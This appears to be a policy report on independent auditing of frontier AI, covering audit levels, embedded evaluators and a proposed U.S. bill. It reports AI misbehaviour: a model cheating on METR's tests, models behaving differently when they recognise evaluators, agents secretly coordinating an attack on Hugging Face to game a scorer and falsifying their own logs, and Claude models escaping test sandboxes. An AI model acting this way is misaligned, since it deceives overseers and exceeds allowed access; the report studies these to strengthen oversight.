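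Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged that the best existing work had reached only AAL-1. They thought AAL-2 could be feasible by mid-2026, and AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027, if companies and donors invested in the methods.

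The best published assessments are now probably somewhere between AAL-1 and AAL-2. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the AI agents they used internally. METR saw the companies' most capable internal models and some private information about how staff used them. This was broader than an AAL-1 audit of a single system, but it covered only one month and METR called it a pilot.

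### One test, three answers

Even a skilled assessor with a cooperative developer may not get a usable number. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find its "50% time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model with a long horizon can do more work without help, which also gives it more scope to do things its operators don't want.

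OpenAI gave METR the finished GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without the usual safety restrictions, and access to the model's raw reasoning. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

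| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The same test results can give different time horizons depending on how the assessor scores cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 40 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the assessor discards the four tasks. Its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is therefore below, above or exactly 40 hours, even though everyone agrees on what the model did.

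Each method of scoring attempts in which a model cheats has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly but found a shortcut first. Counting it as success credits the model with skills it may not have, although breaking a test is also a worrying skill. Discarding those attempts left METR with no data on several of its longest and most informative tasks.

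METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for a barefoot person and over 3,000 for the same person in boots, which would mean the scale was broken.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. This judgement is reasonable, but it depends partly on other test scores shared by OpenAI, the company under assessment, and partly on the assumption that the new model followed the long-term trend in AI capabilities rather than making a sudden leap.

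OpenAI also had to approve METR's account before publication. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on private information. It warns readers not to treat the exercise as "robust formal oversight".

### What a certificate could say

Suppose a law denied certification to any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would pass under METR's standard method, with the whole confidence interval below the limit, but would fail under either of the other two methods. Its developer would argue for the standard method and could cite METR's use of it as a precedent. Whoever writes the certification rules would have to settle such questions before the test, including some that nobody has thought of yet.

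No assessor can honestly certify that a frontier model is safe. A certificate could state that a particular version of a model, with particular settings, did not show a specified dangerous ability when a qualified team spent a month looking for it. It should also state what the team could not examine. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the assumptions behind their findings, and want a finding to lapse automatically if one of its assumptions stops being true.

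Assessors can be more definite about a company's conduct. An auditor with AAL-2 access could certify today, with fair confidence, that the company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results. But this would not show whether the tests could have detected the danger.

### Models that recognise tests

In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, reported that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they think they are talking to. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* explains that the researchers gave models the same tasks but varied the identity of the user. When the user seemed to work for an AI laboratory, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length, though the average effect was small. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says that older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they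 had recognised the user, but newer ones do not. An assessor who reads a newer model's reasoning may therefore not notice that it is behaving differently.

Passing a safety test is weaker evidence of safety if dangerous models can recognise the test. Suppose 20 out of 100 models would misbehave in real use, and half of those recognise the test and behave well during it. Then 90 models pass, ten of them dangerous, so a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 11%. If nine in ten of the dangerous models recognise the test, 98 models pass, 18 of them dangerous. A pass then lowers the chance only to about 18%, so the assessor learns almost nothing from it.

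A bad result is more informative than a good one. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed and reported it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR could become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks an ordinary test before release can't distinguish a better-behaved model from a stealthier one, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

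Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that assessors need to sample a model's work when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Steinhardt objects that this does not reveal new problems before they happen. Samples of real use could still help assessors judge how well their test results predict everyday behaviour. They would reveal little about an ability that few users ever ask for, such as helping with a biological weapon.

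### Before and after the test

A correct finding can soon go out of date, because a developer can change a model's standing instructions, the filters on its answers or the tools it can use without changing the model itself. If an assessor tests a model without internet access and the developer switches on internet access a week later, the results no longer apply to the product in use. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". Under their proposal, AAL-2 auditors would compare statistical signatures to confirm that customers are using the model that was tested. A new release or a serious incident would trigger another review, and software would monitor the parts that change from day to day.

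Other dangers arise before release, as Apollo Research, a group that tests whether models deceive their developers, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Long before the public can use it, a model that works against its developer's intentions could start running unauthorised agents inside the company or interfere with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the controls around the model, such as whether the company monitors every internal use, which a test of the finished model does not cover.

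METR's study of the four companies did cover internal use. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the study concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge. That was a useful warning, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face soon afterwards, in July.

About 95% of the agents in that attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a perfect assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol in June would therefore have missed most of the danger. In January, Brundage and colleagues had called this mistake "portfolio blindness", which occurs when an auditor examines the most visible system while a riskier one runs elsewhere in the company.

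### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to investigate its agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, plus more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

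The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit known flaws in software. Its designers had unintentionally included many impossible tasks. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for other agents, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but joined anyway, partly because they were inclined to help one another.

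Some agents also learned to falsify the record of their own actions. The investigators found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. These all appeared to be small experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler falsification. Any audit that relies on logs may therefore be unreliable, because the system under investigation may have tampered with them.

Extra visits made the investigation much better. At first the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied another set of nearly 1,200, using a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To estimate how much of the agents' activity on the board they now had, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had sent each one. Their estimate was a little over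 90%. Other assessors could use the same method when a company selects their evidence.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed to limit the investigation to seven questions. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or how agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. They could not search the company's infrastructure themselves or run the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated.

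The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read. The investigators gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, although that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI could redact any private information from the published account. The investigators' confidential report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 exact quotations in public, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says it noted in the published account any other redactions that were important to its conclusions. More troublingly, METR admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings. An investigator with a legal right of access would not need to worry about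 future invitations.

The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did and why, but it was not meant to determine whether OpenAI manages its models safely.

Safety tests can also cause harm. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had escaped onto the internet from supposedly sealed cybersecurity tests and got into outside organisations' real systems. The tests were misconfigured, and an outside contractor was involved. Anyone who tests dangerous abilities therefore needs secure facilities as well as expertise. Before a test begins, the developer and the assessor also need to agree who will check that it is isolated.

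### Evaluators inside the laboratories

On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside frontier AI companies. At Anthropic they would have access comparable to the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. By the end of November both companies had appointed assessors, but on quite different terms.

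| Developer | Assessor | Subject | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Six staff with employee-like access; can publish without approval, subject to narrow redactions |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
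| Anthropic | Faculty, Accenture's AI business | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Early stage, with more limited access and publication rights than METR; Anthropic pays |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine controls on themselves or their successors | Six staff for four months; can publish its conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |
| OpenAI | METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Two separate assessments |
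| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site; will report to the company and the public |
| OpenAI | Goodfire, an AI company | Models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers; will also publish findings |

Anthropic gave METR the strongest terms. It announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that the work had begun. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR's staff have company computers and office space but cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require specific redactions, and METR may dispute them publicly without revealing the redacted content. Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over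 what evaluators could publish, so the negotiations seem to have changed Anthropic's position. If the arrangement lasts for months, it could produce the first audit that clearly meets AAL-2.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named its four assessors. They can access model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems as each assessment requires, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Earlier outside testers usually had much less access. But Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

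Access to staff is the most obvious weakness. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. An engineer who is not on the list might know that someone switched off a monitor during a training run, but say nothing because Apollo's team would have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to interview employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

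Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, since the assessors need permission to talk to staff and few employees do. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is allowed to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. That term deserves copying, because readers can then at least tell whether "we found no problem" means that Apollo looked everywhere or only in a few places.

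Embedding auditors in a laboratory has critics even where access is generous. Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people more than documents, because even a million files are useless to someone who doesn't know where to look. But he expects auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff to find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". An assessor could reduce the risk by regularly rotating the staff it places at the laboratory and having colleagues who have never worked there review the findings.

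Some of the evidence would help an attacker, so Chiodo's further claim that any right to redact defeats the purpose goes too far. METR's right to challenge redactions is a sensible compromise, but the public learns from it only that a dispute exists. Someone with access to the full report would have to decide who is right. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators.

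The choice of Faculty raises a more ordinary concern about commercial ties. Anthropic pays Faculty for its work, and Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

### How many organisations could do this work

Since July, seven outside organisations have carried out investigations at Anthropic or OpenAI or received embedded or evaluator roles there: METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire, SecureBio and Faculty. Anthropic is also talking to Hugging Face and several others. Perhaps ten organisations could carry out part of a serious audit, if we include a few capable groups that neither company has invited.

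Far fewer organisations could lead a company-wide audit. Most of the seven specialise in one subject, such as biological weapons or deception. METR seems to be the only one that has published an assessment of risks from internal AI use at several frontier companies. Probably one organisation can lead a company-wide audit now, and two or three more could learn to fairly soon.

METR is also busy. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026, about one every three months. METR now has teams or assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI, and has also been investigating the breaches by Claude models. It accepts no payment from developers for its assessments, so higher fees would not by themselves persuade it to take on more work.

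Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. Six people can't do that at a large laboratory. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs makes a similar point in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, noting that large banks have teams of resident examiners. Companies like his sell security services, so he has an interest in more testing, but he is right that six people would struggle just to keep up with the reading.

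The main obstacle to auditing frontier models is a shortage of people who understand them well enough and don't already work for a developer. Money is a smaller obstacle. Brundage and colleagues' minimum estimate for AAL-2 audits of six leading developers is $6 million in total, while Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or $200 million a year.

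This shortage limits the reforms that worked in Gujarat. If only one lead auditor is available, a public agency can't assign lead auditors at random or have an equally qualified second team repeat the work. It could appoint METR to lead every audit and hire specialists for each subject, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for auditors that lack some of the expertise. But METR might then make the same mistake at every laboratory, and hardly anyone outside the industry would be able to catch it.

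## Who has the right to decide how much risk is acceptable

Even if METR had all the staff it needed, it could not settle whether a frontier model should go on sale. Its researchers might estimate that the model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of helping someone commit a mass killing this year, but they could not determine whether that chance is low enough by learning more about AI.

Whether a developer meets a standard is mostly a matter for experts, but choosing the standard means deciding how much danger some people may impose on others. A skydiver accepts the risk of her own jump, but the people a badly guarded model might kill have not agreed to that risk.

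The two decisions overlap in practice. A tester who passes every ambiguous result exposes the public to a little more risk to spare the developer a delay. AI specialists also lack some of the relevant knowledge. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* argues that the expertise needed to reduce harm effectively and legitimately often lies outside the companies that build the models. Still, the distinction helps show which decisions a tester should leave to someone else.

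### Three grounds of legitimacy

Nobody can ask every person on Earth for permission to release a model, and if everyone's permission were required, a single refusal would block the release. Whoever decides how much risk is acceptable therefore needs some other claim to authority. One is democratic consent, in which the people who bear the risk can choose and remove those who set the standard. Another is a fair and open procedure, in which an impartial decision-maker hears the people affected, gives reasons, treats similar cases alike and allows appeals. The third is good results, meaning that people are in fact safer at a reasonable cost.

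Julia Black, in *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* (2008), studied regulators with no state mandate, such as the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for forestry. She calls a regulator legitimate when the people it governs, and those on whose behalf it governs, believe it has the right to govern. She deliberately leaves open whether they ought to believe this.

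Acceptance is especially important to a regulator without legal power, because it has few other ways to make anyone comply. Its supporters therefore have bargaining power. When the European Union and the United States supported the private board that writes international accounting standards, they demanded a new body to represent the public interest. Black observes that they did not think expertise in accountancy was enough.

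She also cites the legal scholar Michael Froomkin on ICANN, the private organisation that manages internet domain names. He thinks ICANN can legitimately coordinate technical tasks but not make wider policy, because it makes decisions in private with few participants. Similarly, an AI assessor might have the right to decide how to test a model for help with bioweapons, but not how much help is tolerable.

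It also matters who accepts a regulator as legitimate, because a regulator can easily win the approval of the companies it oversees by asking little of them. Black mentions that parts of the chemical industry regarded Responsible Care as legitimate, but King and Lenox found that its members cut pollution more slowly than other companies.

### What each mechanism can claim

A legal mandate has the best claim to democratic consent, because voters can remove the legislators who passed it. That consent is incomplete, since an engineered disease would not stop at the American border and people in Kenya or India cannot vote for Congress. Defenders of a mandate can answer that foreign governments may set their own conditions for entering their markets, and that no private body represents people abroad any better.

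Governments can still act unfairly. Third Way, which supports mandatory vetting, complains that the Trump administration lifted export restrictions on an Anthropic model without explaining why or saying what had made the model safe. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) objects to relying on a few executives' discretion, but thinks a federal review run by intelligence agencies and influenced by the industry would be no better. A statute can reduce unfairness by requiring written reasons and allowing appeals. The state's claim to decide well depends on whether it can hire people who understand the evidence.

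The main argument for a certification market is that competing specialists may test models better than officials could. When critics object that nobody elected these specialists, supporters reply that the specialists don't choose the goal. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets the standards for outcomes and companies opt in to being checked. The reply is a good one where the government does set the outcome, but it fails for California's new law, which sets no outcome, and for most of Ball's proposal, in which certifiers write nearly all of the standard.

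When certification is voluntary, only the company consents to it. According to Weil, a new pilot scheme in Connecticut lets the state approve up to five certifiers, whose certificates would help companies defend themselves in court. Someone injured by a certified product could therefore have a weaker case because the defendant holds a certificate from a certifier it chose.

Peer reviewers can claim to know what good practice looks like. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", so the developers also decide when an assessment is appropriate. The best defence of this arrangement is that doctors and engineers have long set many of their own professional standards. But in the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a court ruled that an entire industry can fall short of reasonable care. Two tugboats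 had lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radios, and the court held the owners liable even though few tugs carried radios at the time. When reviews are confidential, outsiders also can't see what the profession has decided to tolerate.

### When benefits must outweigh catastrophe

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Jay Obernolte's U.S. House bill, would require the largest developers to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO). The IVO would judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as precautions good enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

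In an example with invented figures, an assessor expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits over a year. The assessor's best estimate is that the model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills 100,000 people, but the assessor can't rule out a chance as high as 1 in 40. If each life is valued at $10 million, the expected loss on the best estimate is 100 lives, or $1 billion.

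| How the assessor does the weighing | Benefits | Expected harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts all anticipated benefits and uses the best estimate of risk | $20 billion | $1 billion | Pass |
| Counts only benefits that last year's model could not provide | $500 million | $1 billion | Fail |
| Counts all benefits but uses the highest risk it can't rule out | $20 billion | $25 billion | Fail |

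The evidence is the same in each row. The bill does not specify which benefits count, how cautious to be about uncertain risks, or what a life is worth.

The test can also give results that many people would reject. On the assessor's first method, the model would pass with any risk below 2%. The developer could pass without adopting a safeguard costing $5 million that would halve the risk, because the benefits already outweigh the danger. The test would also allow twice as much risk from a model that earned twice as much.

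However, someone has to weigh the risks of AI models against their benefits, and the dispute is over who should do it. A ban on all risk would ban every useful model, including one that might save more lives through medical research than it endangered. Ignoring those benefits would harm patients, who have not consented either.

The argument that the bill delegates a political choice has four premises:

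1. Applying the test means weighing benefits to some people against a risk of death for others.
2. Expertise alone cannot settle how much weight each deserves.
3. Only someone with authority from the public may make such a choice for people who have not agreed to it.
4. The bill leaves the choice to a private assessor.

The first premise follows from the definition. An economist might object to the second because agencies already put a dollar value on a life, partly by studying how much extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs. But those workers chose their risk and were paid for it, so their wages don't show how much risk a stranger should have to accept without compensation.

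The third premise needs qualifying, because juries also decide how much risk is reasonable and nobody elects them. But a jury gets its authority from a public court, which summons citizens more or less at random and excludes those with a stake in the case. A developer would choose its own IVO and could replace it. An assessor therefore needs public authority and independence from both sides, but it doesn't have to be elected.

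Supporters of the bill would dispute the fourth premise because, in their view, an IVO would only apply rules that public officials made. Congress would choose the test, and an Under Secretary of Commerce would write minimum requirements for assessments after public comment. The Under Secretary would license an IVO only after approving its plan, and could order repeat assessments. If models that the IVO had verified turned out to fall short, the Under Secretary would have to revoke its licence unless the IVO had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

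That reply works only if the rules settle the choices in the table, and the bill doesn't require them to. Applicants propose their own metrics and methods, and the Under Secretary must find them adequate for achieving "acceptable levels", but the definition of that phrase is still open. Two IVOs could judge the same model differently, and its developer could hire the more lenient one. Revoking a licence is a good remedy for dishonest or careless work but a poor way to set a standard, because the Under Secretary would say how much risk was too much only after an IVO had accepted it.

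After a disaster, it would also be hard to know whom to blame, which Black discusses as the problem of "many hands". The Under Secretary could say that the IVO approved the model, the IVO could say that it followed its licensed plan, and the developer could say that it had passed. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue the IVO only if they could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The developer would have to publish the IVO's report with redactions, but the government's copy would be exempt from freedom of information requests.

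It would be better for the IVO to estimate the probability and scale of each danger, and report how uncertain those estimates are, while a public official decides under a published rule whether the risk is acceptable. Nuclear power offers a precedent. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of dying promptly in an accident, or about 1 in 2 million a year. Engineers can argue about whether a plant meets that goal, but they don't choose it, and it is no looser for more profitable plants. The Under Secretary could write a similar rule under the bill as it stands, or Congress could require one.

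### What the Constitution allows private bodies to decide

American courts ask a narrower question about private power: whether a private body decides or only helps a government agency decide. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set hours and wages for the rest. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised law under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

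The Court drew the same distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A private company helps run a federal programme that subsidises telephone and internet service, and it calculates how much money the programme needs. The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three because the Federal Communications Commission keeps the power to decide.

Private enforcement is more contentious. Congress let a private authority write and enforce safety rules for horse racing. The Fifth Circuit federal appeals court struck the law down in 2022 because the Federal Trade Commission had too little power over the rules. Congress then gave the commission power to change them. In 2024 the same court accepted the revised rulemaking but held that the authority still had too much freedom to investigate and punish. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits upheld the law. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told the Fifth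 and Eighth Circuits to reconsider their decisions in light of *Consumers' Research*, without saying which court was right.

The timing of government review also matters. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA, the securities brokers' body, from expelling a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. Expulsion would have put the firm out of business, so a later review might have come too late. In a 2016 case about Amtrak, the national passenger railway, the same court held that Congress may not give a self-interested company regulatory power over its competitors.

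IVOs under the U.S. House of Representatives bill would probably survive a legal challenge, because they would only report, recommend and refer urgent dangers. Only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model, after making a separate finding. Under the bill's section on IVOs, a developer would face fines for refusing access or failing to respond to a report, but not simply for receiving a bad one. The bill's vague benefits test would probably survive too, since Congress may leave hard choices to an agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle", and courts have accepted principles as loose as the "public interest".

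Other designs would be at greater legal risk. Hadfield and Clark would let the government authorise certifiers to collect fines, so a federal version should let developers appeal to an official. If Thomas's industry body wanted to ban a laboratory from operating, *Alpine* suggests that the supervising agency should review the ban before it took effect. The Amtrak case suggests that rival laboratories should not vote on each other's releases. These limits on Congress don't apply in the same way to California's IVOs, because each state's constitution governs how far its legislature may delegate.

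Courts mostly check whether an official has the power to overrule the private body. An official who approves every recommendation without reading it might satisfy the courts, but would do little to make the decision legitimate.

### Whom the public trusts

Surveys show wide support for testing but much less confidence in the obvious testers. In a Carnegie Endowment survey in spring 2026, roughly three in four Californians said the government should require testing of advanced AI models, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). This does not mean they want government employees to do the testing.

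The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and published the results in April 2025. In the survey, 62% said they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% said the same about companies developing and using AI responsibly. In a Gallup survey of more than 3,000 American adults in spring 2025, 72% said independent experts should run safety tests, more than chose either the government or the companies.

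Together, these answers fit a system in which the law requires tests and independent experts carry them out. They are weaker support for any actual certifier, because the phrase "independent expert" is appealing and respondents might be less enthusiastic if told that the developer would choose and pay the expert. A survey could test this by giving each version of the question to half of its sample.

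In 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. The median share across countries was 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Most of the leading developers are based in the United States, so an American certificate may carry little authority with many of the people it is supposed to reassure.

In Black's terms, opinion data can show whether people regard a checker as legitimate, but not whether they should. Enron's investors, for example, presumably trusted its auditor before the company collapsed. A majority in a survey also doesn't amount to consent, because respondents make no binding decision and usually don't have to weigh downsides. Respondents to these questions were not asked how large a chance of catastrophe they would accept in return for better medicine or cheaper software. Still, low trust suggests that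 a checker will have to publish its reasons, since few people will take its word.

### Capture, moats and the harms left out

Choosing what to measure can favour companies as much as choosing how much risk to allow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by Miranda Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva, warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Researchers who checked 391 employers in the city found published audits from only 18. Employers had a lot of discretion over whether the law covered them, so the researchers could not tell how many of the rest had broken it.

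Broadband Breakfast reports that the paper also warns about capture and "regulatory moats", meaning rules that protect established companies from new competitors. The benefits test in the FRONTIER Act would be easy to capture, because the developer knows most about what its model might achieve and gains from an optimistic forecast. An IVO with no expertise in medicine or economics might accept the developer's figures.

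As with Thomas's industry body, delay could be a bigger barrier to newcomers than cost, since the few good assessors might serve their largest clients first. Companies could also shape the standard to keep competitors out. Jefferson Public Radio reports that McNerney, who wrote California's law on IVOs, has called on countries and companies such as Anthropic and Google to create standards committees. Company engineers would be valuable on a committee that designs tests, but if they sat on one that sets the acceptable risk, they would be deciding how much danger their employers may impose on everyone else, and perhaps how hard it should be to compete with those employers.

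The paper also objects, in Broadband Breakfast's summary, that the industry's proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, 2026) discusses many such harms, including unfair hiring, mass surveillance by immigration authorities, threats to voting, and the effects of data centres on housing and health. Few of these would count as catastrophes under the FRONTIER Act, which sets the same thresholds as California's SB 53. The bill also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, so lawful federal surveillance could not count however many people it affected.

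This focus makes practical sense. Assessors are scarce, and testing for bioweapons takes different skills from finding discrimination, so a verifier that had to judge every effect of AI on society would judge most of them badly. Other laws already prohibit many kinds of discrimination.

The FRONTIER Act restricts the risks that IVOs consider to catastrophic ones, but it does not restrict benefits in the same way. Suppose a model saves employers $2 billion a year by sorting job applications, and unfairly rejects 100,000 people. The savings could help the model pass, but the rejections would not count against it because they are not a catastrophe. If Congress wants IVOs to consider only catastrophic risks, it could have them compare those risks with a fixed limit and ignore the benefits.

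## How the three mechanisms combine in practice

If Congress set a fixed limit on catastrophic risk, people would still have to measure each model against it, receive the results and act on them. The main American schemes of 2026 divide these jobs among different people, so they combine certification markets, legal mandates and peer review. The FRONTIER Act would add a licensed market to a legal mandate. The White House accord relies on hired auditors and on standards that the companies write together. Both leave most of the outside checking to private assessors, but neither makes the assessors' findings final.

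### Two private checkers under the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte and five colleagues from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of any tier above it in this table.

| Tier | Who belongs | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
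| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; hire an auditor every year; summarise the risks of internal use every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the past three years | Retain a licensed IVO |

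The framework duty would apply only to developers that meet both the revenue test and the spending test, so a start-up with no sales would be exempt, as in California. The Under Secretary of Commerce, who would run the scheme, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If cheaper training methods let smaller companies build dangerous models, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

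Very large developers would have two outside checkers. The yearly auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied" with its own framework, as in Illinois. The IVO judges whether the framework is good enough. Suppose a framework lets a model train with internet access as long as an employee reads the logs once a week. If the employee did so every week, the auditor would find that the developer complied, but the IVO could still say that a week between readings is far too long.

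The auditor and the IVO would both have a right to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. The developer could make the auditor read documents on the premises and restrict its notes. It could impose only "narrowly tailored" security rules on the IVO, which would have to report any serious limit on what it saw. These terms are stronger than those OpenAI gave its embedded assessors, who can speak freely only to employees the company has approved.

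The rules on payment are weaker. For the yearly auditor, the bill has the same bans as Illinois on result-dependent fees and financial ties, but it has no such rule for IVOs and leaves their conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations. Developers would choose and pay both the auditor and the IVO, so the conflict of interest that the Gujarat trial removed would remain unless the regulations dealt with it. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, which would work as a back-check, but the bill doesn't require back-checks or specify who would choose the second assessor.

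### After a bad report

An IVO would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not hold back a bad report. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to respond, and the IVO would have another seven days to say whether the plan was enough. The developer would then have to send the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary no later than 30 days after receiving the report.

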